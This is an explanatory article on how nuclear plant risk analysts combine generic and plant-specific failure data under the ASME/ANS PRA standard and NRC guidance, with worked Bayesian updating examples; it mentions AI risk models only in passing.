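# Plant-specific updating of generic failure data under the ASME/ANS PRA standard, and comparable rules for AI risk models

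## PRA parameters, the standard and the regulator

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a model that combines accident scenarios with their frequencies to estimate risk. Operators of nuclear power plants use PRAs to estimate, among other things, how many times per year a reactor can be expected to suffer core damage. That estimate depends on many smaller ones of how often pumps, valves and generators fail, which analysts take from records pooled across many plants and from the plant's own record. In the United States, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and the American Nuclear Society (ANS) specifies when the pooled figures are enough and when an analyst has to combine them with the plant's own. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, uses Regulatory Guide 1.200 to endorse the standard with changes. Researchers now build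 similar risk models for AI systems, often using expert judgement for the numbers, which raises the question of which nuclear rules would carry over.

### From basic events to core damage

A PRA begins with initiating events, such as a broken pipe or the loss of the grid connection, which disturb normal operation and require the plant's safety systems to respond. For each one, analysts determine which equipment must work to keep the core cooled. They lay out the sequences in which some of that equipment works and some fails, and they break each system's failure down into failures of its parts and errors by its operators. The breakdown stops at the basic event, the smallest failure that has its own probability in the model, such as "pump A fails to start". Parameter estimation supplies those probabilities.

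The two results that matter most to the regulator are core damage frequency and large early release frequency. The NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020), the third revision of Regulatory Guide 1.200, defines the first as the summed frequency of all accidents that uncover and heat the core until enough fuel is severely damaged to harm public health if it escaped. It defines the second as the summed frequency of accidents in which radioactive material escapes quickly, before emergency measures around the site take effect. Analysts calculate the first with a Level 1 PRA and need part of a Level 2 PRA for the second.

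A single parameter can greatly change the core damage frequency that a PRA estimates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant loses grid power 0.03 times a year, each of its two emergency diesel generators fails to start once in 100 attempts, and the last remaining means of cooling fails once in 20. If the failures are independent, this sequence leads to core damage with a frequency of 0.03 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 1.5 in ten million per year. If the true failure probability for each diesel is instead 3 in 100, the frequency rises ninefold, to about 1.4 in a million per year, because the parameter enters the product twice. A real PRA would also include a separate basic event for both diesels failing from a shared cause, and that event also requires data.

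### Why one plant's record is rarely enough

For reliable equipment, a plant usually can't get these numbers by counting its own failures. A standby pump that operators test once a month accumulates 120 demands (occasions on which it has to start) in ten years. If the true failure probability is 1 in 1,000 per demand, there is an 89% chance that the ten-year record contains no failure, and the average wait for the first one is over 80 years. With no failures recorded, dividing failures by demands gives zero, and every scenario that depends on this pump failing then has zero probability in the model. The clean record is also weak evidence that the pump is a good one, because a pump five times as likely to fail, at 1 in 200, would still get through its 120 tests without a failure 55% of the time.

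Generic data get round the shortage. These are failure estimates that draw on many plants or on a whole industry, where there are enough pumps and enough tests for failures to show up in the count. The price is relevance. This particular pump may come from a different manufacturer, move dirtier water or get better maintenance than the average one. Plant-specific data, meaning the failures, demands and running hours on record at the plant itself, have no such problem of relevance, but there are few of them. (Running hours matter for equipment that starts properly and then breaks down. Analysts express that kind of failure as a rate per hour.)

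Analysts usually start from the generic data and adjust for the plant's own record. They express the generic knowledge as a probability distribution over the parameter's possible values, called the prior. Its width reflects how much plants differ and how uncertain analysts are. They then use Bayes' theorem to update the prior with the plant's record, which gives more weight to the values that fit the record best. The updated distribution is called the posterior. A short record without failures usually changes the distribution only slightly, while a long record with several failures can change it a lot.

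### How the standard divides up the work

This leaves the analyst to decide which generic source to use, what counts as a failure, how many pumps to pool, and whether to go through the maintenance log at all. The standard narrows these choices, which could otherwise lead two competent people to quite different numbers for the same pump.

The current edition, ASME/ANS's *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024), has nine parts. Part 1 contains general requirements, including sections on expert judgement, peer review and keeping the model up to date. Part 2, which includes data analysis, covers internal events at a plant running at power. Later parts cover floods, fires, earthquakes, high winds and other hazards.

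For each technical field the standard has a few high-level requirements, and under each of them a list of supporting requirements, the numbered clauses that a reviewer can actually check. The code DA-D1 therefore stands for data analysis, high-level requirement D, first supporting requirement. Some supporting requirements also come in grades, the Capability Categories, which affect how much plant-specific work an analyst must do. In paraphrase, the high-level requirements for data analysis are these:

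- **DA-A:** define each parameter clearly, including the basic event it belongs to, the component boundary and the probability model.
- **DA-B:** pool components into one group only with regard to their design, environment and conditions of service.
- **DA-C:** choose generic estimates and collect plant-specific data in a way that fits those definitions and groups.
- **DA-D:** base each estimate on relevant generic and plant-specific evidence, combine the two where feasible, and describe the uncertainty.
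- **DA-E:** document the analysis.

Only DA-D covers updating itself, but it depends on the clauses before it. The component boundary in DA-A determines which parts belong to a component, and so which failures count against it. Suppose a generic source treats the circuit breaker that connects a diesel generator as part of the generator, while the plant's staff log breaker faults separately. An analyst who combines the two data sets without noticing will make the plant's diesels look more reliable than they are, even though the arithmetic is correct. DA-B, on grouping components, matters for a similar reason. Pooling four identical pumps that are tested monthly usefully raises the number of demands over ten years from 120 to 480, but if one of the four draws silty river water, pooling hides its worse performance.

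DA-E requires the data analysis to be documented, which allows other people to find errors of this sort. The *data analysis documentation* for OpenPRA, an open-source PRA software project, lists three supporting requirements under DA-E, and the software's designers aim to make the data work completely traceable.

ASME/ANS describe the standard as a set of minimum requirements for a technically adequate analysis. It mostly specifies what an analyst must achieve and leaves the choice of method open. Since 2022, the standard has put references to particular methods and handbooks in notes. These notes give one way to meet a clause and are not formal requirements.

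### What the NRC's endorsement does

ASME and ANS are professional societies and cannot require plants to follow their standard. The NRC's endorsement connects the standard to regulation. According to the NRC's *Risk-Informed Activities Technical Guidance Program*, NRC staff may have no objection to a provision or may take exception to it, in which case they describe the problem and propose a resolution. An appendix to Regulatory Guide 1.200 lists these exceptions and clarifications for the 2009 edition, so an analyst has to read the standard and the appendix together.

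The NRC's endorsement also covers only the standard's own text, not other documents the standard refers to, such as a handbook of failure rates. Under the NRC's rule for these secondary references, such a document can be used only with appropriate justification unless the agency has written it into its regulations or endorsed it in a guide.

The guide describes one approach that the NRC staff accept for judging whether a PRA is good enough to support a regulatory decision. It is not a regulation, so plant operators may use another approach if they can give a sufficient basis for it. In its 2020 Federal Register notice of the same title, the NRC repeats that compliance is not required. The notice classifies the guide as a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress review what agencies issue, but this classification does not oblige plants to follow the guide.

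The guide is voluntary, but operators have a strong reason to follow it, because doing so can shorten the NRC's review. Suppose an operator wants permission to keep a diesel generator out of service for longer during repairs, and offers PRA results to show that the added risk is small. NRC staff then need some reason to believe the PRA. Under the guide, they rely on their own positions on what an acceptable PRA contains, the endorsed standard, and an independent peer review of the model against that standard. If all three are in place, the staff can skip an in-depth review of the base PRA, the model of the plant as built and operated from which the operator derived the results. They concentrate on key assumptions and on the weak points that the peer reviewers found. An operator who takes another route gives up this shorter review. Greg Bowman, then deputy director of the NRC's Division of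 Risk Assessment, called the guide "foundational" when he presented the draft of Revision 3 to the agency's advisory committee on reactor safeguards.

Detailed checking of failure data therefore happens mostly outside the NRC. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) describes a process in which teams of experts compare a PRA's inputs and results with the supporting requirements. The process is sponsored by the reactor owners' groups, which are associations of the companies that run the plants. The NRC endorses the procedure and reads the results, and it may look deeper when a request is novel or the circumstances are unusual. For an ordinary pump in an ordinary application, though, the peer team may well be the only outsiders who check where its failure rate came from.

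For some newer plants, NRC endorsement of a standard has direct legal consequences. Companies that hold a combined licence, a single licence to build and operate a reactor, must by regulation have a PRA by the time they first load fuel. The PRA must cover every type of initiating event and mode of operation for which an NRC-endorsed standard existed a year earlier. The companies must upgrade it every four years, with the same one-year cutoff. For example, if the NRC endorses a standard for reactors during shutdown, these companies must add shutdown to their PRAs at the first upgrade due at least a year later. Operators of older plants have mostly used the guide for applications they chose to make.

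### Which edition counts in 2026

ASME and ANS have revised the standard faster than the NRC has endorsed it. The table follows the history in the foreword to the 2024 edition and adds the NRC's position.

| Edition | What was new | NRC endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | First ASME standard, for internal events at power | Replaced by later editions |
| 2008 | Merger with two ANS standards, on external hazards (2003) and internal fires (2007) | Replaced by the 2009 edition |
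| 2009 | Addendum to the merged standard | Yes, with exceptions and clarifications |
| 2013 | Second addendum, which the societies reaffirmed in 2018 | No, apart from a 2017 alternative to the seismic part |
| 2022 | Substantial revision: many more supporting requirements, two Capability Categories in place of three, a new section on newly developed methods | None found |
| 2024 | Minimal editorial changes; expanded requirements in two clauses on human reliability only | None found |

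Revision 2 of the guide, issued in March 2009, endorsed the 2009 edition of the standard. The NRC issued Revision 3 in December 2020 and kept that endorsement nearly unchanged, although the 2013 edition had been out for seven years. Revision 3 mainly added material on peer review, newly developed methods and the definitions of certain terms.

Revision 4 of Regulatory Guide 1.200 does not seem to have appeared by October 2026. On its guidance page, last reviewed in March 2025, the NRC said it was planning another revision, which it expected to endorse the 2022 edition of the standard. The NRC's *Power Reactors (Division 1)*, updated in August 2025, lists Revision 3 as the latest. In June 2026, the documents that the NRC (2026) had open for comment included draft guides on component testing and diesel generators, but nothing on 1.200. This evidence is indirect, since a draft could have opened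 and closed for comment between those dates. A draft published after June would probably not be final yet, because Revision 3 took about six months to go from public draft to release.

The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.247 is the counterpart of Regulatory Guide 1.200 for reactors that do not use ordinary water as coolant. In the first trial version, issued in March 2022, the NRC endorsed a 2021 ASME/ANS standard that shares much of its content and structure with the 2022 edition. It has therefore already accepted a similar text, though only on a trial basis and for other reactors. The NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2026) reissued the guide in August 2026 with minimal changes, for a further three-year trial. The NRC's *Evaluations of Risk Assessments for Risk-Informed Decision-Making for Regulatory Applications*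 (2026), a draft from the same month, would give staff additional guidance on reviewing PRAs and other systematic risk evaluations.

An executive order of May 2025 told the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations and guidance. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes the 553-page proposed rule that followed. The rule would amend Parts 50 and 52 of the federal nuclear regulations, the two parts under which Regulatory Guide 1.200 applies. It is unclear how this would affect the guide.

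For now, an analyst at an operating plant has to work with two editions of the standard. The 2009 edition, which has three Capability Categories and is subject to the NRC's exceptions, allows a lighter review. The 2024 edition has two categories and is the one ASME and ANS regard as current. The NRC's guide and the 2024 edition already share definitions of a PRA upgrade, which calls for a new peer review, and PRA maintenance, which does not. Both took these definitions from the same report by the Pressurized Water Reactor Owners Group.

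## When generic data are enough and when plant data are required

Supporting requirement DA-D1 determines when an analyst must use a plant's own record. This depends on the Capability Category and, in Category II, on how much the basic event affects the calculated risk. An analyst working to Category II can take the failure probability of a minor valve straight from an industry database, but must also look at the plant's record for a pump that strongly affects the core damage frequency.

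### What each category requires

ASME sells the standard, and public documents reproduce only parts of it. The NRC guide quotes a sentence of DA-D1 that applies to Categories II and III. NukeWorker, a website that offers a data tool for PRA analysts, paraphrases the clause for the same two categories. In outline, the rules in the 2009 edition are these:

| Category | Events that need plant-specific evidence | Source for all other events |
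|---|---|---|
| I | Events that model unusual features of the plant's design or operation | Generic data |
| II | Significant basic events | Generic data |
| III | All basic events | (No other events) |

Under Category I, generic data are enough unless the equipment is unusual, however important it is to the risk. For example, a cooling pump may have failed five times in ten years at a plant whose core damage frequency depends heavily on it. If the pump is a common model in ordinary service, an analyst working to Category I may still give it the industry-average failure probability. Category I is enough for some purposes. Slides on the NRC website describe a peer reviewer who wanted more documentation on basic events. The plant showed that the information met the requirement at Category I, and the slides list this as a sufficient justification.

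Under Category II, the analyst has to estimate the probability of each significant basic event from generic and plant-specific evidence together, normally by Bayesian updating. The analyst may leave out the generic evidence after justifying that the plant's own data are enough to establish the value and its uncertainty, but few components fail often enough for that. The relative uncertainty of a failure count is roughly one divided by the square root of the count, so it is about 50% after four failures and 10% after 100. Generic data are enough for events that are not significant, even if the plant has good data of its own.

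Category III extended the same treatment to every basic event. The NRC's one amendment to DA-D1 concerns the statistical method for combining the evidence, so it does not affect which events need plant data.

These rules are minimums. EPRI (2013) advises data analysts to use as much plant-specific history as possible, and industry information where plant data are insufficient or unavailable. An analyst who follows that advice would use the maintenance log for a minor valve if the log is good, although DA-D1 does not require this at Category II.

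### Why Category II is the usual target

NRC staff expect Category II to be acceptable for most applications. They equate it with current good practice, which the NRC defines as practices that the commercial nuclear industry widely accepts and uses, that publicly available analyses have shown to be technically acceptable, and that the NRC accepts. EPRI quoted an almost identical statement of this position in 2013, seven years before Revision 3 of the guide.

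This argument is based on accepted practice and does not establish that generic values are accurate enough for the events that Category II exempts from plant-specific updating. Whether they are depends on how well the significance thresholds identify the events that matter.

Some applications need more than current good practice. PRAs do not normally model pipe failures, for example, but an operator who wants to change how the plant inspects its pipes needs a model that includes them. For other applications, Category I may be enough for some requirements. Each requirement has its own grade, so the same PRA can meet DA-D1 at Category II and another requirement at Category I. An operator who follows the guide must tell the NRC if an application relies on any part of the model graded lower than the application needs.

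ASME/ANS removed Category III from the whole standard in 2022 because Category II already calls for refined and realistic analysis of the risk-significant elements. They did not want to discourage analysts from going further, but saw no need to codify that work in a standard that sets minimum requirements. Under DA-D1, analysts can still update the minor events with plant data, but they no longer qualify for a higher category by doing so.

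The change probably left the other two grades of DA-D1 much as they were. The foreword to the 2024 edition lists the major modifications of 2022, which don't include a new rule on when to use plant data. It describes the intent of the overall standard as consistent with the previous version. But ASME/ANS also added and removed supporting requirements, so an analyst moving from the 2009 edition can't assume that a clause has kept its number or exact wording.

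### How analysts measure significance

Under Category II, whether an event needs plant data depends on two importance measures that analysts calculate from the model. Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of the risk that comes from scenarios involving the event. Risk achievement worth is the factor by which the risk would rise if the event were certain to happen. If R is the core damage frequency, R₀ its value if the event could never happen, and R₁ its value if the event were certain, then:

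- Fussell-Vesely importance = (R − R₀) / R
- Risk achievement worth = R₁ / R

The NRC glossary defines a basic event as significant if its Fussell-Vesely importance is greater than 0.005, meaning it is involved in more than 0.5% of the risk, or if its risk achievement worth is greater than 2, meaning the risk would more than double if the event were certain to happen. The definition covers human errors as well as equipment, and the NRC applies it to the 2009 edition as part of its endorsement.

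Suppose a plant has a core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year. One of its valves fails with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and if it were certain to fail, the core damage frequency would rise by 20 in 100,000 per year. Scenarios involving the valve then contribute about 20 in 100,000 × 1 in 10,000, or 2 in 100 million per year. That is 0.2% of the total, so the valve's Fussell-Vesely importance is 0.002, below the threshold for that measure. Its risk achievement worth is (1 + 20) / 1, or 21, which is more than ten times the threshold for that measure, so the valve is significant and the analyst has to use plant evidence for it.

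The table compares this valve with two other invented events at the same plant.

| Event | Probability | Rise in core damage frequency if certain, per year | Fussell-Vesely importance | Risk achievement worth | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valve from the example | 1 in 10,000 | 20 in 100,000 | 0.002 | 21 | Yes |
| Unreliable pump | 1 in 50 | 0.4 in 100,000 | 0.008 | 1.4 | Yes |
| Minor valve | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 in 100,000 | 0.00005 | 1.5 | No |

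The two measures catch different kinds of event. In a model where the risk rises in a straight line with the event's probability p, they are linked by a simple formula:

Risk achievement worth = 1 + Fussell-Vesely importance × (1 − p) / p

Risk achievement worth passes its threshold first when an event's probability is below about 0.5%, so it is the deciding measure for very reliable equipment, such as the valve in the example. At higher probabilities, which are typical of equipment that fails fairly often, Fussell-Vesely importance is the deciding measure.

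Whether an event is significant also depends on which total the analyst divides by. For the purposes of the Capability Categories, the standard measures significance within a hazard group, such as internal events, fires or high winds. A plant might have a core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year, with high winds contributing 5 in 10 million, including 5 in 1 billion from the failure of one door. The door failure accounts for 1% of the wind risk and is therefore significant in that group, although it accounts for only 0.05% of the plant's total. An analyst who checks every group will still find any event that would be significant overall, because an event's overall share is a weighted average of its shares in the groups.

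### Whether a low generic value can hide an important event

One objection to Category II is that it is circular. Analysts need event probabilities to calculate importance, many of which initially come from generic data. If a generic value is far too low, the event may look unimportant. Analysts then don't have to check the value against the plant's record, and the error stays in the model.

The objection is sound for Fussell-Vesely importance, which falls roughly in proportion to the probability. If the generic value for the valve in the example were ten times lower, at 1 in 100,000, its Fussell-Vesely importance would drop from 0.002 to 0.0002. Its risk achievement worth would still be about 21, because that measure is calculated with the event's probability set to 1, regardless of the generic value. Using both measures helps because a low generic value does not normally stop an event from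 being significant if the plant depends heavily on the component.

The error from a single missed event is also limited. If the event's risk achievement worth is correctly calculated and no greater than 2, the core damage frequency at most doubles even if the event is certain to happen. If its true probability were 1 in 10, the core damage frequency would be at most about 10% higher than the model's result.

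This limit applies to one error at a time, but errors in generic data can come in groups. Two identical pumps usually share one generic failure probability, so if it is wrong for one, it is probably wrong for both. Suppose the generic probability is 1 in 10,000 for each pump, and core damage follows if both fail in a situation that arises 0.05 times a year. If the model's total core damage frequency is 1 in 100,000 per year, each pump has a risk achievement worth of 1.5 and a tiny Fussell-Vesely importance, so neither is significant. But if the true probability is 3 in 100 for each pump, their joint failure adds 4.5 in 100,000 per year, and the core damage frequency is five and a half times the modeled value.

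An analyst with a good model would normally have some warning in this case, because the model's separate basic event for a shared-cause failure of both pumps would have a risk achievement worth of about 5,000. But some groups of dissimilar components have no modeled shared cause, and their generic values may all be too low because they come from the same old database. The analyst can look for such groups by changing the values together. The NRC similarly recommends sensitivity analyses that vary key assumptions individually and in logical combinations.

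PRA software can also miss a significant event because, to keep calculations manageable, it discards combinations of failures whose frequency is below a cut-off. Suppose a component has a generic failure probability of 1 in 100,000 and leads to core damage in 40 combinations with other failures. The other failures in each combination have a joint frequency of 5 in ten million per year, so each combination has a frequency of 5 in a trillion per year. If the cut-off is 10 in a trillion per year, the software discards all 40 and calculates a risk achievement worth of 1 for the component. The correct value at this plant is 3, so the low generic value has caused the software to miss a significant event.

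Under the NRC guide, analysts must choose a cut-off that keeps significant contributors, and lower it until the core damage frequency is stable. The stability test would not reveal this component, because the 40 combinations together make up only 0.002% of the total. The analyst would have to set the component's probability to 1 and solve the whole model again.

Pessimistic values elsewhere in the model can also make an event appear less significant, because both measures divide by the total risk. If an event would add 1.5 in 100,000 per year to a core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 per year, its risk achievement worth is 2.5. If cautious assumptions about other equipment double the calculated total, the event's risk achievement worth falls to 1.75 and it no longer counts as significant. The NRC acknowledges that such conservatism can bias importance measures. The thresholds also can't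 be used to identify failures that the analyst left out of the model, because those failures have no importance value.

Analysts should therefore not treat the first list of significant events as final. New plant data change some probabilities and the total, which can bring other events over a threshold. Analysts can find these events by repeating the calculation after the update, but the group errors and discarded combinations need the separate checks.

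### Rare initiating events and fires

Some parameters come mainly from generic data even when they strongly affect the result. Initiating-event frequencies have their own clauses, which also generally call for plant data. In NukeWorker's paraphrase, the analyst combines generic and plant-specific data by a Bayesian update (IE-C4), uses the most recent applicable plant data and justifies any exclusions (IE-C2), then compares the results with generic sources and explains the differences (IE-C12). This works for common events because a plant that has one unplanned shutdown a year builds up a useful record in a decade.

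For rare and extremely rare initiating events, IE-C13 directs the analyst to use industry generic data, because one plant's record barely changes the estimate. If the industry has recorded one large pipe break in 5,000 years of reactor operation, the expected number at a plant with 30 years of operation is 0.006. Adding those 30 years without a break to the industry data lowers the estimated frequency by only 0.6%.

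The analyst may still need plant information to turn a generic rate into a frequency. In an example from the 2009 edition, which the NRC reproduces, an electrical bus (a conductor that distributes power to other equipment) fails at a rate of 1 in ten million per hour at a plant that runs at power 90% of the time. The frequency of this failure at power is therefore 0.0000001 per hour × 8,760 hours per year × 0.90, or 7.9 in 10,000 per year. NRC staff added that the calculation assumes the failure rate is right for conditions at power, since frequencies may differ between operating states.

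The NRC guide similarly describes fire ignition frequencies as coming from U.S. nuclear industry experience, possibly with the plant's own experience added. Analysts generally turn to other sources only if the industry record provides no representative frequency. For external floods, however, the guide calls for a frequency based on site-specific data, because the hazard depends on the plant's location.

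### Common-cause failures

A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more components from a shared cause, such as a maintenance error that staff repeat on both diesel generators. These events often have a very high risk achievement worth because they disable the backup as well as the main equipment. DA-D1 alone would therefore require plant evidence for the failures a plant sees least often. If a diesel fails to start once in 100 attempts and 5% of those failures also affect the second diesel, both fail together in 5 of every 10,000 tests. A plant that tests the pair monthly would see this about once in 170 years.

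DA-D5 to DA-D7 deal with common-cause failures, and NRC staff have no objection to any of them. DA-D5 covers the choice of model. Category I allows the simplest kind, which uses a single factor for the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. For significant common-cause events, Category II calls for one of a few established models. NukeWorker gives the alpha factor model as an example, in which the analyst estimates what fraction of failure events involve one component, two components, three and so on.

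These models let the analyst use both kinds of data for one event. With the single-factor model, the probability that both diesels fail from a shared cause is the failure probability of one diesel multiplied by the shared fraction, here 0.01 × 0.05, or 5 in 10,000. The 0.01 can come from generic data updated with the plant's own tests, while the 0.05 comes from an industry database and the plant can hardly check it for itself. The probability that both diesels fail independently is only 1 in 10,000, so the result depends heavily on the shared fraction.

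Under DA-D6, the analyst uses generic common-cause values, which must be consistent with the plant's experience and the component boundaries. In the 2009 edition, Category III also called for analysts to screen industry events for relevance to the plant. For example, a plant that draws its water from a clean lake might exclude failures caused by river silt at other plants.

DA-D7 requires analysts to screen common-cause events and independent failures on the same basis. Suppose a database contains 10 common-cause events and 190 independent failures, so 5% of the events have a common cause. An analyst who discards five of the common-cause events as irrelevant, but never examines the independent failures, gets 5 out of 195, or 2.6%. If the same criteria would also have removed 95 independent failures, the correct figure is 5 out of 100, which is still 5%, and the one-sided screening has nearly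 halved the estimate.

### Repair

Some PRAs take credit for repair, meaning that they include the chance that staff will fix a failed component before core damage occurs. This lowers the calculated risk, so the probability of a successful repair needs evidence. According to the NRC, the only commonly used way to estimate it is from actuarial data, that is, records of how long past repairs took. DA-C15 covers the collection of these records. The 2009 edition required analysts to identify instances of plant-specific "or" applicable industry experience. NRC staff were concerned that analysts could read the "or" as permission to ignore the plant's record in favour of industry data.

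The NRC therefore required analysts to examine the plant's own record first. Under its version of DA-C15, they may add industry experience when the plant's own is insufficient to estimate the probability that a repair fails. NRC staff expected this to happen often, because a plant is likely to have too little data on components such as pumps. Repair estimates may therefore still rest largely on industry data.

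The 2009 edition also had no requirement for turning the collected repair times into a probability. The NRC added one as DA-D9, which applies in all three categories. For each component whose repair the PRA models, the analyst estimates the probability that staff fail to repair it in time to prevent core damage. This probability depends on the accident sequence, so the same pump can need several values. If a plant has recorded four repairs that took 3, 5, 9 and 30 hours, three would have been too slow for a sequence that leaves 4 hours and one for a sequence that leaves 24, giving failure probabilities of 75% and 25%. Four repairs are too few to support either estimate well, so under the NRC's version of DA-C15 the analyst would now add repair times from other plants.

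## Combining the two sources by Bayesian updating

Under DA-D1 in the 2009 edition, the analyst combines generic and plant-specific evidence for significant components using a Bayesian update or an equivalent statistical process. The analyst chooses between two kinds of prior. A noninformative prior contains almost no knowledge about the parameter, so the plant's record determines most of the result. The other kind represents how much the failure rate varies between plants in the industry data.

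The NRC clarified this clause, reasoning that no other approved statistical process exists for combining the data. An analyst who follows the guide therefore uses Bayes' theorem but must still choose a prior. According to EPRI, DA-E2 requires analysts in every Capability Category to document why they chose their prior.

### Updating a failure rate

For equipment that breaks down while running, the parameter is a rate λ, in failures per hour. Analysts usually describe the number of failures x in T running hours with a Poisson distribution:

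P(x failures) = (λT)^x × e^(−λT) / x!

This formula assumes that the rate is constant and that failures are independent. If one cause makes several pumps fail at about the same time, EPRI advises analysts to count them as one failure in the update.

For the prior, analysts commonly use a gamma distribution. It has two parameters, α and β, its mean is α/β, and its density is proportional to λ^(α−1) × e^(−βλ). By Bayes' theorem, the posterior is proportional to the prior multiplied by the probability of the data. If we leave out all factors that don't contain λ, the product is:

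λ^(α−1) × e^(−βλ) × λ^x × e^(−λT) = λ^(α+x−1) × e^(−(β+T)λ)

The right-hand side is another gamma distribution, with parameters α + x and β + T. The analyst therefore updates the prior by adding the plant's failures to α and its running hours to β. Statisticians call a prior conjugate if the posterior belongs to the same family, as it does here.

EPRI works through an example with circulating water pumps that failed once in 130,000 running hours. The generic source, an NRC report on industry-average performance, gives a gamma prior with α = 1.655 and β = 364,900 hours. The posterior has α = 2.655 and β = 494,900 hours, so its mean is 2.655 / 494,900, or 5.36 failures per million hours. This lies between the prior mean of 4.54 and the plant's own figure of 7.69, because the posterior mean is a weighted average of the two:

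(α + x) / (β + T) = β/(β + T) × α/β + T/(β + T) × x/T

The prior has a weight of 364,900 / 494,900, or about 74%, and the plant's record has the other 26%. The prior counts for as much as 364,900 hours of running, or about 42 years for one pump. The database behind a prior may cover far more time than its β. If failure rates differ widely between plants, the prior has a small β, because even many millions of hours of industry experience give little information about any one plant.

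DA-D3 asks for uncertainty intervals as well as the estimate itself. For these pumps, the 5th and 95th percentiles of the two gamma distributions give the following 90% intervals:

| | Mean, per million hours | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 4.54 | 0.62 | 11.4 |
| Posterior | 5.36 | 1.31 | 11.7 |

The plant's one failure makes very low rates less plausible, so the lower end of the interval doubles. The upper end hardly moves. An analyst can calculate these percentiles in a spreadsheet, but EPRI warns that β in Microsoft Excel is the inverse of the β in the formulas above. Entering 494,900 instead of 1/494,900 gives a meaningless result.

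The same arithmetic shows when a new update is worthwhile. EPRI calculates that if a component has run without failure since the last update for 5% of the prior's hours, the mean falls by only 4.8%. For the circulating water pumps, 5% is about 18,000 hours. But a single failure in those hours would raise the mean by 53%.

### Which prior to use when nothing has failed

For failures on demand, such as a pump that doesn't start, the analyst estimates a probability p instead of a rate. The number of failures x in n demands follows a binomial distribution, which is proportional to p^x × (1−p)^(n−x). The conjugate prior is the beta distribution, which is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1−p)^(β−1) and has a mean of α/(α + β). Multiplying the two gives a beta distribution with parameters α + x and β + n − x, so the analyst adds the number of failures to α and the number of successes to β.

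EPRI's example is again the circulating water pumps, which started successfully in all of 80 demands. The generic source gives a beta prior with α = 0.881 and β = 394.2, which has a mean of 2.23 failures per 1,000 demands. After the update, the mean is 0.881 / 475.1, or 1.85 per 1,000. The prior has a weight of 83% in the updated mean.

Suppose the analyst instead uses the Jeffreys prior, a standard noninformative prior. For a probability, this is a beta distribution with α = β = 0.5. The posterior mean is then 0.5 / 81, or 6.2 per 1,000, more than three times as high with the same plant record. If two such pumps back each other up and fail independently, the probability that both fail is 11 times as high.

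The constrained noninformative prior lies between these two. It keeps the mean of the generic data but has a much wider spread. For a failure rate, it is a gamma distribution with α = 0.5 and β chosen to give that mean. For a small probability, a beta distribution with α = 0.5 is a close approximation. For the pumps, β is about 224, so the prior carries the same weight as roughly 224 demands, compared with 395 for the industry prior and one for the Jeffreys prior.

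The table shows the posterior mean per 1,000 demands under each prior, for EPRI's record and for two less fortunate ones.

| Failures in 80 demands | Industry prior | Constrained noninformative prior | Jeffreys prior | Plant data alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.85 | 1.64 | 6.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.96 | 4.9 | 18.5 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 6.1 | 8.2 | 30.9 | 25 |

With no failures, the constrained prior gives the lowest estimate of the three, because data move a weaker prior more easily, down as well as up. It is therefore not the cautious choice here, though analysts might think so because it admits more uncertainty.

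The industry prior is the natural choice if the plant's pumps resemble those in the database. EPRI considers the constrained prior a good choice if the analyst isn't sure that the generic data fully apply, though it noted in 2013 that few analysts used this prior. EPRI recommends a noninformative prior if the plant has extensive data, or if experts can't agree on a prior. With extensive data, the choice of prior hardly matters, and the analyst saves the work of constructing a better prior. For example, with 20 failures in 8,000 demands, the Jeffreys prior gives 2.56 failures per 1,000 demands and the industry prior gives 2.49.

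The Jeffreys prior is hard to defend for reliable equipment with a short record. EPRI warns that it can overstate the failure probability by several orders of magnitude, because when no failures have been recorded, the result depends almost entirely on how many demands the plant has recorded. For equipment that dominates the risk, EPRI prefers an informative prior, even if it rests only on expert judgement of the bounds. Overstating one component's failure probability also makes other components look less significant, so it is not simply a safe error.

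Analysts can also err by skipping the update because nothing has failed. EPRI reports that peer reviewers found this unacceptable at Category II. The reviewers calculated that as few as 200 to 1,000 demands without a failure could halve the mean. For the pumps in the example, it would take 395 such demands.

The choice of prior can change a decision as well as an estimate. Youngblood (2016), in *Bayesian analysis approaches to risk modeling*, compared several methods for deciding whether to rate equipment green, the NRC's best performance grade, or white, the next one down. All of the methods apply Bayes' theorem correctly. White became the better choice at 11 failures with a constrained noninformative prior, and at six with a prior that gave more weight to extreme values. When he used a whole set of priors at once, white was clearly better only at 22 failures.

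### Checking the posterior

Bayes' theorem produces an answer whether or not the analyst's assumptions are right, as Youngblood points out. DA-D4 therefore requires the analyst to check that the posterior is reasonable, given the relative weight of the prior and the plant's data. EPRI lists several checks, some of them named in the clause itself:

- **Collapsed distributions.** Some software divides the possible values into bins and gives each bin a probability. If nearly all the probability ends up in one bin, the posterior looks far more certain than it should.
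- **Odd shapes.** A posterior with two peaks, for example, needs an explanation.
- **Conflict.** The analyst looks for inconsistencies between the prior and the plant's data.
- **Overly narrow priors.** If even a large amount of plant data barely moves the posterior, the prior may claim more knowledge than anyone has.
- **Implausible means.** The analyst compares the posterior mean with the data that went into it.

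EPRI reports a case in which one component had failed once and the posterior mean lay outside the prior's uncertainty bounds. Peer reviewers judged that the plant had not met the requirement because it had neither examined nor discussed the inconsistency.

Prior-data conflict can be measured. The analyst asks how probable the plant's record was according to the prior, before the update. For a gamma prior, averaging the Poisson probabilities over all values of λ gives the probability of exactly k failures in T hours:

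P(k) = Γ(α + k) / (k! × Γ(α)) × (β/(β + T))^α × (T/(β + T))^k

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The analyst adds up the probabilities of x or more failures if the plant has had more than expected from the prior mean, or of x or fewer if it has had fewer. EPRI treats a result below 0.05 as strong evidence of inconsistency. For the circulating water pumps, the prior gives a probability of 0.4 for at least one failure in 130,000 hours, so there is no sign of inconsistency.

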